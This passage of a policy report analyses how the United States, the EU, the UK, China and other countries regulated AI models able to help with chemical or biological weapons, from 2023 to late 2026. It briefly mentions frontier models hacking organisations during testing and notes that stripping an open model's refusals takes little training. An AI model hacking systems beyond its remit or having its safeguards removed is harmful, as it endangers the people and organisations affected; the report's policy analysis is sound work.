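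Because the Defense Production Act is about industrial capacity, much of the bureau's explanation for collecting the information concerned whether the defence industry could get enough good AI. The bureau would use the reports partly to decide whether the government needed to "stimulate development" of these models. Preparing for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons came last in its list of reasons. The Act was written to secure military supplies, so it is an awkward basis for regulating the information AI models could give terrorists. It gave the bureau a much clearer power to demand information from developers than to forbid a model's release.

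### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could easily have imposed stricter requirements, and by September 2024 it had passed no law requiring developers to prevent AI-enabled chemical or biological threats. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King made the most ambitious proposal, a framework for addressing extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have required developers to notify a federal oversight body before training a covered model and to get a licence before releasing it.

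The senators' framework expressly covered models intended for biological or chemical engineering, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would therefore have been much stricter than Biden's order for the largest general-purpose models and weaker for biological ones. The framework was only an outline, but a version of it was introduced in the Senate in December 2024 as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. That Congress ended a few weeks later, and the bill did not advance.

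Other bills were more modest. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced in July 2023, would have required health officials to assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. The bill mentioned open-source models, but it placed duties on the government rather than AI developers.

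### California's SB 1047

California came much closer to imposing a binding duty of care. In late August 2024, its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, and to expensive modifications of those models.

The bill centered on "critical harms". The first one listed in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) is mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. Others include major cyberattacks on infrastructure and serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. A harm counted only if the model caused or materially enabled it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, which would have protected a developer whose chatbot merely repeated a textbook.

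Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess it and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. Neither the executive order nor the proposed federal rule contained a similar ban.

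The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have required developers to get a yearly independent audit from 2026. It would have protected employees who told the state about dangers, and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to the definition of a covered model.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, while Anthropic, after winning some amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public false confidence because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

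Newsom's first objection is strong for biology, since a $100 million threshold misses every design tool that a university could afford to train. But it supports adding the smaller tools and doesn't explain why the largest models should have no such duty in the meantime. The second objection is much weaker for weapons. A hospital's diagnostic system may need more scrutiny than a program that drafts emails, but someone who wants help with a nerve agent can ask an ordinary chatbot at home.

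### What became of these measures

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which the executive order had called for. It made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for voluntary testing of new models, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. It also required agencies to plan classified tests for the same threats. The memorandum assigned all of these tasks to the government, and developers could decline to take part.

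The institute had also begun to look beyond general-purpose models, asking for advice on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) refers to its reply, sent in December 2024. The second draft of the institute's misuse guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), appeared in January 2025. It was still voluntary and included an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

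President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction to collect reports, but the Defense Production Act remained, so a later president could restore the reporting requirement without a new law. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the Commerce proposal as never enacted or finalised.

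Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the most powerful AI systems might help people develop CBRN weapons. It recommended that the government evaluate these systems in partnership with developers, but did not require any developer to submit a model. It gave the job of evaluation to the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

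Trump's next major order on the subject, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, was mainly about cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies could volunteer to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials would choose which models to cover based on their ability to help with hacking, so a model that was good at biology but poor at hacking might not be covered. Although the government's general policy was voluntary, the paper also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

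On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the firms to police themselves. The accord, which is also voluntary, provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The binding rules came from the states. Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, including through a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. A California Assembly committee analysis notes an exception, similar to SB 1047's, for information publicly accessible in substantially similar form.

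SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 did. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and they face civil penalties if they break it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. But they don't have to withhold a dangerous model, and according to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the bill, unlike SB 1047, doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so Newsom's complaint about smaller specialised models also applies to the bill he signed.

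New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed counted the creation or use of a CBRN weapon as a critical harm if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. An Illinois bill, SB 315, also includes a CBRN clause. The federal government may challenge these laws, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

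### The United States against the working test

In September 2024, only the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was both binding and aimed at AI developers. The guidance on misuse, the Homeland Security recommendations and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were not binding, because no authority could enforce them.

It may not meet the third because it treats chemical weapons unevenly, although a generous reader could say it does, since the United States also had criminal statutes on both chemical and biological weapons.

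The fourth condition is much harder to meet. The duty applied to general-purpose models only above a size that almost none had reached, and it did not cover most biological design tools. Specialised chemistry models were effectively exempt. For the fifth condition, the order had provisions on synthetic DNA but no equivalent for chemicals.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 did not change this result, because the bill would not have taken effect until January 2025 and even then would not have covered the smaller design tools or the materials.

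## Did the European Union's AI Act cover chemical and biological weapons?

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, was stricter than anything in force in the United States, but the relevant parts did not yet apply in September 2024. The Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.

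The Act also applies to foreign companies that supply models in the EU, including the American companies behind most of the leading ones.

### Which models present a systemic risk

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The rules for systems depend on the system's purpose. They ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and impose requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. Neither the banned practices nor the high-risk uses include weapons or biological research, so the rules for models are the relevant ones.

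Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The heaviest duties apply only if the model presents a systemic risk, meaning one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's wide reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which roughly means through the businesses and products that build on the model.

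Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, puts the cost of training on that scale at tens of millions of euros. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers considerably more models. Outside estimates place GPT-4 just above the EU threshold.

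Recital 111 describes computing power as one of several relevant approximations of what a model can do. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. It can also designate a smaller general-purpose model individually if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models.

### What their makers have to do

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack.

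This goes well beyond President Biden's executive order, which required companies to report the results of any tests they chose to run. The EU requires companies to run tests and mitigate the risks they find. However, the article does not expressly forbid releasing a dangerous model, and "mitigate" leaves open how much risk may remain.

The Act mentions weapons in Recital 110, but not in Article 55. The recital says that "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as the ways a model could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using a weapon. Other risks it lists include cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

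This recital is not legally binding, but it indicates what the legislators intended. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, describes another of the Act's recitals the same way. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a law's preamble cannot justify departing from its articles.

The recital still matters because the definition of systemic risk is open to interpretation. The legislators named chemical and biological weapons when explaining what they meant by the term, so a developer would find it hard to argue, for instance, that a nerve agent attack on one town falls outside the definition because it would not spread across a value chain. The Commission reads the Act the same way. Its first example of a systemic risk is the lowering of barriers to chemical or biological weapons development, which it gave in an answer published in 2025, though the recital was already in the Act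 in 2024.

Convergence Analysis was right that the EU had no binding requirements specific to models that could help with CBRN weapons. But the general duty in Article 55 covers such models, and it makes no distinction between chemical and biological weapons.

### Military work and scientific research

Article 2(3) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover some of the settings in which a weapons programme might begin. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24 justifies it partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by the role of international law in military matters.

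A defence laboratory could therefore use a purpose-built AI system to study nerve agents without having to comply with the Act, though the Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid the laboratory from developing a chemical weapon.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells the same chatbot to the public and to an army must follow the Act, because the product also has a civilian use. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, says national security is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which EU law does cover. A police unit using AI to investigate a suspected poison plot could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

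Marc-Michael Blum, in his chapter for Reinhold and colleagues, argued that regulating civilian AI would also limit its use for weapons. This seems right for terrorists, who would probably use commercial or freely available models, and for governments that rely on the same products. In the same collection, Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan argued more cautiously that the Act could affect military AI at least where the technology is dual-use. Neither effect would constrain a state that trains its own model in secret. Blum also stressed that regulation is needed to prevent misuse and that countries need to work together against chemical warfare.

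The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The second exemption is narrower than it looks for the largest models, because Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be long before training ends.

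### Did a biological design tool fall under any duty?

RoseTTAFold, a small protein-folding tool, would need about 27,000 times as much training compute to reach the EU's threshold. More importantly, it is not a general-purpose model, since it predicts the structures of proteins and little else. Article 51 lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot designate RoseTTAFold either.

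ESM3, the much larger protein model from EvolutionaryScale, is harder to classify. The Commission's questions and answers quote recital 98, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and was trained on billions of proteins in roughly this way. A lawyer could also argue that designing enzymes, antibodies and fluorescent proteins are distinct tasks.

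The argument is probably wrong. The Commission accepts that a model restricted to one kind of data can be general "if the modality is flexible enough", but its examples are text, audio, images and video. In guidelines of July 2025, it suggested treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 easily exceeds the compute threshold, but it generates proteins. The guidelines also give examples of models that fall outside the rules even when they are very large, such as models for playing chess or predicting the weather.

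Even if a court accepted that ESM3 was a general-purpose model, its training compute of about 10²⁴ FLOP was a tenth of the amount needed for the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission would have to designate it individually as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Those criteria include the type of data a model takes in and produces, with biological sequences given as an example. The drafters had therefore considered biological models, but the criteria apply only to models that already count as general-purpose.

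The rules for AI systems don't fill the gap. Drug discovery and protein design are not on the high-risk list, and many design tools would qualify for the research exemption. AI systems under free and open-source licences are also exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on banned practices or transparency, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. A university that publishes a protein-design tool or a specialised chemistry model for other scientists therefore has no duty under the Act to check whether it could help someone make a weapon.

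The Act reaches design tools indirectly in one situation. A large language model may be able to operate specialist software, as ChemCrow does, and Recital 110 lists access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. The language model's developer should therefore consider what the model could do with a protein-design program, although the program's developer has no matching duty.

### The Code of Practice

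Article 55 doesn't explain how to test whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The Act left that detail to a code of practice, which independent experts began drafting in the autumn of 2024 with advice from almost 1,000 stakeholders. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before Article 55's duties began.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the code that deals with weapons, and it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these providers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the code can't skip CBRN even if it thinks the danger is remote. The chapter covers help that lets more people attempt an attack and help that would make an attack worse.

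A company has to identify the risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they are not. It must repeat these steps until every risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead with the model until then. This is close to the ban on release that California's SB 1047 would have imposed. But each company sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office, so two companies could reach different decisions about very similar models.

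The code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, though the Commission can take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

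### Small models and open models

The duties for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk category have very little to do with weapons. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and certain other details are exempt from the documentation requirement, but they must still meet the other two, which are mostly about copyright.

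Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption, so the provider of a very large open-weight model has the same duties as providers of comparable closed models. In practice, it may need to meet them before release because, as the Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers, risks are harder to mitigate afterwards.

The threshold leaves out some capable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published an open-weight model called V3 in December 2024 and reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission could designate such a model, but until then the provider would have no duty under Article 55 to test whether it could help with weapons.

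Most people who modify models also avoid the obligations placed on model providers. Someone could download an open-weight model and train it further on virology papers, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous questions. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this person becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission's choice is understandable, because a lower threshold would turn thousands of hobbyists and small firms into regulated model providers. But it means that the original developer has to anticipate how others will modify the model.

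### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models were binding for a year before the Commission could fine providers for breaking them. Its power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than the fine for ignoring Biden's reporting requirement.

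The Commission can also demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company just for refusing to cooperate. For weapons risks, these powers are probably more useful than the fines, since the aim is to deal with a dangerous model before somebody uses it.

No fine under Article 101 is known so far. A fine within two months would have been unusually quick, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. Providers also have until August 2027 to make models comply if they put them on the market before August 2025, which includes every model on sale in September 2024. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, found that the guidelines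 left some ambiguity about how enforcement would work for these older models.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The amended text keeps the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission can still designate only general-purpose models, so the Act treats biological design tools as it did before.

### The position in September 2024

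The Act was law in September 2024, but it fails the first condition of the working test because developers did not have to follow Article 55 for another eleven months and no authority could yet enforce it. Companies had good reason to start preparing in 2024, and some no doubt did. The Act would meet the condition today.

The second and third conditions are easier. The general duty to mitigate systemic risk, read with recital 110, plainly covers both chemical and biological weapons. The Act was better in this respect than the American order, whose interim list of dangers omitted chemical weapons.

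The Act fails the fourth condition, and waiting for its duties to begin did not fix this. A company with a very large chatbot has to test whether it can help with weapons, while a laboratory with a powerful protein or chemistry model does not. There is a case for concentrating on chatbots, since they have far more users and need less expertise, but the condition requires the rules to cover both kinds of system.

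The fifth condition concerns materials. The Act does not control synthetic DNA, toxic chemicals or laboratory equipment, which the EU has dealt with in separate laws and, more recently, in a proposal on biotechnology.

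## Had the United Kingdom, China or any other country gone further?

China had gone further than the European Union in one respect by September 2024. Its rules for companies that offered chatbots to the public were already in force, while the EU's duties for model makers were still eleven months away. But those rules did not mention chemical or biological weapons, and the Chinese guidance that did was not binding. In the United Kingdom, government experts tested models for chemical and biological weapons risks, but no law required companies to cooperate. Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Brazil had no general AI statute in force.

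### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government chose not to write an AI law and instead asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five general principles in their own fields. This is reasonable for an AI system that reads X-rays, which already has a regulator, but no regulator was responsible for checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent.

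The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the institute as staffed mostly by technical experts. Its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Chemical and biological misuse was one of its first subjects, and in May 2024 it published results from testing five language models on expert-written questions in both fields.

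The institute was part of a government department and had no statutory powers. It couldn't demand access to a model, and if it found something alarming it could only tell the company and ministers. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, but Politico had reported two months earlier that several leading companies had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

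The arrangement has some merit. A company may be more open with testers who can't fine it, and testers without a statutory rulebook can change their methods as quickly as the models change. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the government called the institute "world-leading" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and that may well be fair.

But the institute could not test models without access to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* mentions that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. The institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had resumed testing by October 2026, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A foreign government had been able to interrupt Britain's main safeguard against dangerous models, and the institute had no legal right to insist on access.

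The other relevant British policy was the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023, a plan for understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats of every kind, including natural outbreaks. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, looked for any British or American rule that would apply to an AI-generated protein design before someone turned it into physical material. They examined four British policy documents and found no enforceable rule in any of them. They describe the strategy as strategic rather than regulatory, although a 2025 report on its progress recognised that people might misuse AI-enabled scientific tools.

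Manlangit and colleagues wrote their paper at a hackathon without an independent legal check, so it is weak evidence on its own. But they are surely right on this point, because a government strategy can't impose duties on a university or a company.

They also counted 11 protein-engineering models from British institutions and 42 from American ones, among the 103 models whose country they could establish. The count leaves out some influential tools, such as ESM3, which the database they used classed as a general-purpose model. The EU's rules would probably not treat it as one. A legislator who wanted to regulate "biological design tools" would first have to settle disagreements like this.

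### The promised British law

The Labour Party won the July 2024 general election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech on 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, the new government promised to seek legislation that would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The speech announced more than 35 bills, but the government did not propose a specific AI law, as Reuters noted in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024).

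The promise gave very little detail. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* found nothing about the proposed requirements in either the speech or the official background notes. The best clue came from Peter Kyle, who had said in February 2024, before he became technology secretary, that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test results. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill* quotes a June statement in which he described the existing code as voluntary.

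A law like this would have removed the main weakness of the British system by making voluntary cooperation mandatory. It would probably have done nothing about design tools, because Labour's pledge covered only a handful of companies and the largest models.

No such bill had appeared by November 2026. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 came with 37 bills, but *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) noted that there was no AI bill among them. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no plans for further AI regulation in the programme. One of the bills would make it easier to relax existing rules temporarily so that businesses could test new AI products. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced his own AI regulation bill in November 2023, but bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

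The government changed direction somewhat in October 2026, after several incidents in which frontier models hacked organisations during testing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the new plans in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they included amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that the plans put no obligation on AI developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

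Within days the government proposed a stronger measure. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article on the opinion site UnHerd, describes a new clause for the same bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes it, the clause could finally give the institute's work a legal basis.

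It was not yet law on 18 November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee's list of gaps in British law includes the lack of statutory powers to access models or stop a dangerous one, and the lack of stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as those of open-weight models.

A cybersecurity bill is an awkward place for rules on chemical and biological misuse. An incident-reporting rule would cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers, but it might miss a man who spends a month asking a chatbot about growing bacteria, because he has not caused a cyber incident. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government still struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

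The government has been more willing to spend money. Its 2026 Budget plans included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, and a laboratory that would use AI to develop medical countermeasures against new pathogens. The laboratory would receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It might reduce the harm from a biological attack, but it does nothing to regulate AI models, and it makes the government partly dependent on two of the companies it might want to regulate.

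### China's binding rules

China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. According to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video "or other content" for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

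The measures mostly concern information that the authorities consider harmful. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids, among other things, content that incites subversion, advocates terrorism or endangers national security. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. These requirements do restrict which chatbots reach the public, though their main purpose is political.

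The measures do not mention chemical or biological weapons, so Convergence Analysis was right that China had no specific binding requirements for models that could help make them. But an official acting against a chatbot that gave instructions for making a toxin could cite the ban on content that endangers national security, or the rule that services must not endanger other people's physical well-being.

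Article 14 of the Chinese rules is more directly useful. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities, such as trying to make a weapon, must respond, for instance by restricting or suspending the service. It must also keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act had no equivalent duty to report users.

However, this duty begins only when the company discovers the problem. The measures do not expressly require anyone to test beforehand whether a model could give dangerous help. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, went slightly further in a technical document explaining the safety requirements for these services. Most of the document concerned political and discriminatory content, but one short passage asked providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers,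 including the use of models to make biological or chemical weapons. Companies used the document to prepare for their security assessments, so it carried more weight than ordinary guidance, but the passage did not set a test that models had to pass.

China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 applies to AI-enabled biological weapons, although its chapters on weapons and research don't mention AI. Article 61, as translated in China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use biological weapons, or to "instigate, finance, or assist others" to obtain them in any way. The translated text defines these weapons by purpose and quantity, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, and covers agents made by any method, including pathogens designed with AI.

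China's ban on assistance, as translated, doesn't state that the helper must know what the help is for. It could therefore be broader than the American statute on chemical weapons, which requires a person to act knowingly. The difference is probably small, because Chinese criminal law generally punishes only intentional acts, except where a provision sets a different standard. An AI company that knows nothing about a customer's plans is unlikely to be guilty in either country.

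The law also regulates legitimate research. China Daily's text divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must get approval or register it first. Buyers must register purchases of equipment and biological materials that are on official control lists, and private individuals may not own these items. The fine for prohibited research is between one million and ten million yuan, or up to 20 times the illegal gains if those exceed one million yuan. The authorities can also ban a responsible manager from such research for life.

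These controls would apply to a scientist who used a design tool to plan a dangerous virus and then tried to make it. It is less clear whether they apply to the design work itself, and the law sets out no duty for the tool's developer. NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), a page from a site that follows China's legislature, records an April 2024 amendment, which mainly moved responsibilities between ministries.

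### The framework that named the weapons

On 9 September 2024 TC260 released a much more explicit document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which classifies the dangers of AI and recommends measures against each. One of the dangers is that AI could harm national security and public health by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The wording closely resembles the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's order, which also concerned non-experts and listed the same four activities.

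Two of the framework's recommendations deal directly with these weapons. Developers should select their training data strictly enough "to ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Developers and operators should also get better at tracing how customers use their AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. TC260 added that companies providing models abroad should comply with export controls.

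Another recommendation would have brought China closer to the American reporting system. The text in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass an unspecified threshold, and requiring them to have safety protections from design to maintenance. It also recommends that developers test their systems regularly and write detailed reports, but it doesn't call for withholding a model that performs badly.

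DataGuidance's *China*, a legal summary, describes the framework as "neither a mandatory law or regulation, nor a national standard". A company that followed the interim measures and other legislation could ignore every recommendation in the framework without breaking the law.

Even so, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, argue that China is likely to turn such guidance into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States would. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. But labelling helps the authorities control information, which Sheehan and Singer consider the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far. The quick adoption of labelling standards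 is therefore weaker evidence that the recommendations on weapons would become law as quickly.

### What China added in 2025 and 2026

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) compares the first version to a "declaration" of goals and principles. Version 2.0 describes the weapons problem in more detail. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warns of losing control over knowledge of how to make missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and mentions terrorists who might obtain such knowledge from a model that looks up outside documents before answering.

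Sheehan and Singer list misuse for these weapons among the areas that evolved significantly in version 2.0. The description of the danger changed more than the remedy did. The main countermeasure they report, leaving sensitive weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0 in nearly the same words. It also fits poorly with the new description. According to the new framework, as reported by China Daily (2025), the broad datasets used to train models may include foundational knowledge related to these weapons. A developer can remove a document about making a nerve agent, but much of the chemistry behind it is in ordinary textbooks.

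Version 2.0 also recognises that criminals can adapt open-weight models. This matters a good deal in China, whose companies have published many of the most capable ones. Sheehan and Singer found the proposed response unsatisfying because it amounts to assessing more carefully how security flaws spread between models. They also describe Version 2.0 as non-binding.

Two binding measures followed, but neither was about weapons. One was China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and included an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. It gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules but does not require developers to test for chemical or biological dangers.

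The second measure concerned ethics reviews. Rules from 2023 already required universities, research institutes and companies to review some sensitive scientific work, and the government issued separate trial measures for AI in 2026. The draft published in August 2025 would have made ethics committees consider matters such as fairness, transparency and whether people could control the system. It also required a second opinion from outside experts for some projects, including systems able to influence public opinion and highly automated systems that make decisions affecting safety or health. The draft did not list weapons-related capabilities as a separate item. A careful committee could still object to a dangerous design tool, and this type of review has one advantage over the EU's approach because it can cover a small university project.

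### How close did China come?

China probably came closest to having comprehensive rules. In September 2024 it had binding rules for public chatbots, a ban on biological weapons that extended to helping others get them, and controls on biological research and materials. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it also had separate rules on dangerous chemicals. It arguably met four of the five conditions of the working test, if general wording about national security and illegal activity counts as covering weapons.

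The difficulty is the condition on AI systems. The duties in the interim measures concern political content, discrimination and privacy, and would be of little use for checking a protein. They would be of little use even for a design tool offered to the public on a website, which the measures arguably cover because a protein sequence could count as "other content". A laboratory that keeps its design tool to itself is exempt, and it is unclear whether a company that publishes a model's weights for download is providing a service. The AI rules and the biology rules had been written separately, and no binding provision connected them.

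### Seven other countries

Canada had the most developed bill. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which was still before a House of Commons committee in September 2024. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and the classes the government proposed were mostly uses such as hiring, health care and policing. The act did not mention chemical or biological weapons.

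The Canadian bill contained a general criminal offence that might have covered them. It would have applied to anyone who made an AI system available knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical harm, or being reckless about that risk, but only once the harm had occurred. Recklessness is much easier to prove than the knowledge that most weapons statutes require, so the offence could have covered a company that ignored clear warnings about its model. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

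On 5 September 2024, Australia published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails" for organisations that use AI, such as testing systems and keeping records. It also published a proposal to make similar guardrails mandatory in high-risk settings, which suggested covering advanced general-purpose models because nobody could foresee all their uses. These requirements could have covered weapons, although none of the guardrails was specifically about them. In December 2025, the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

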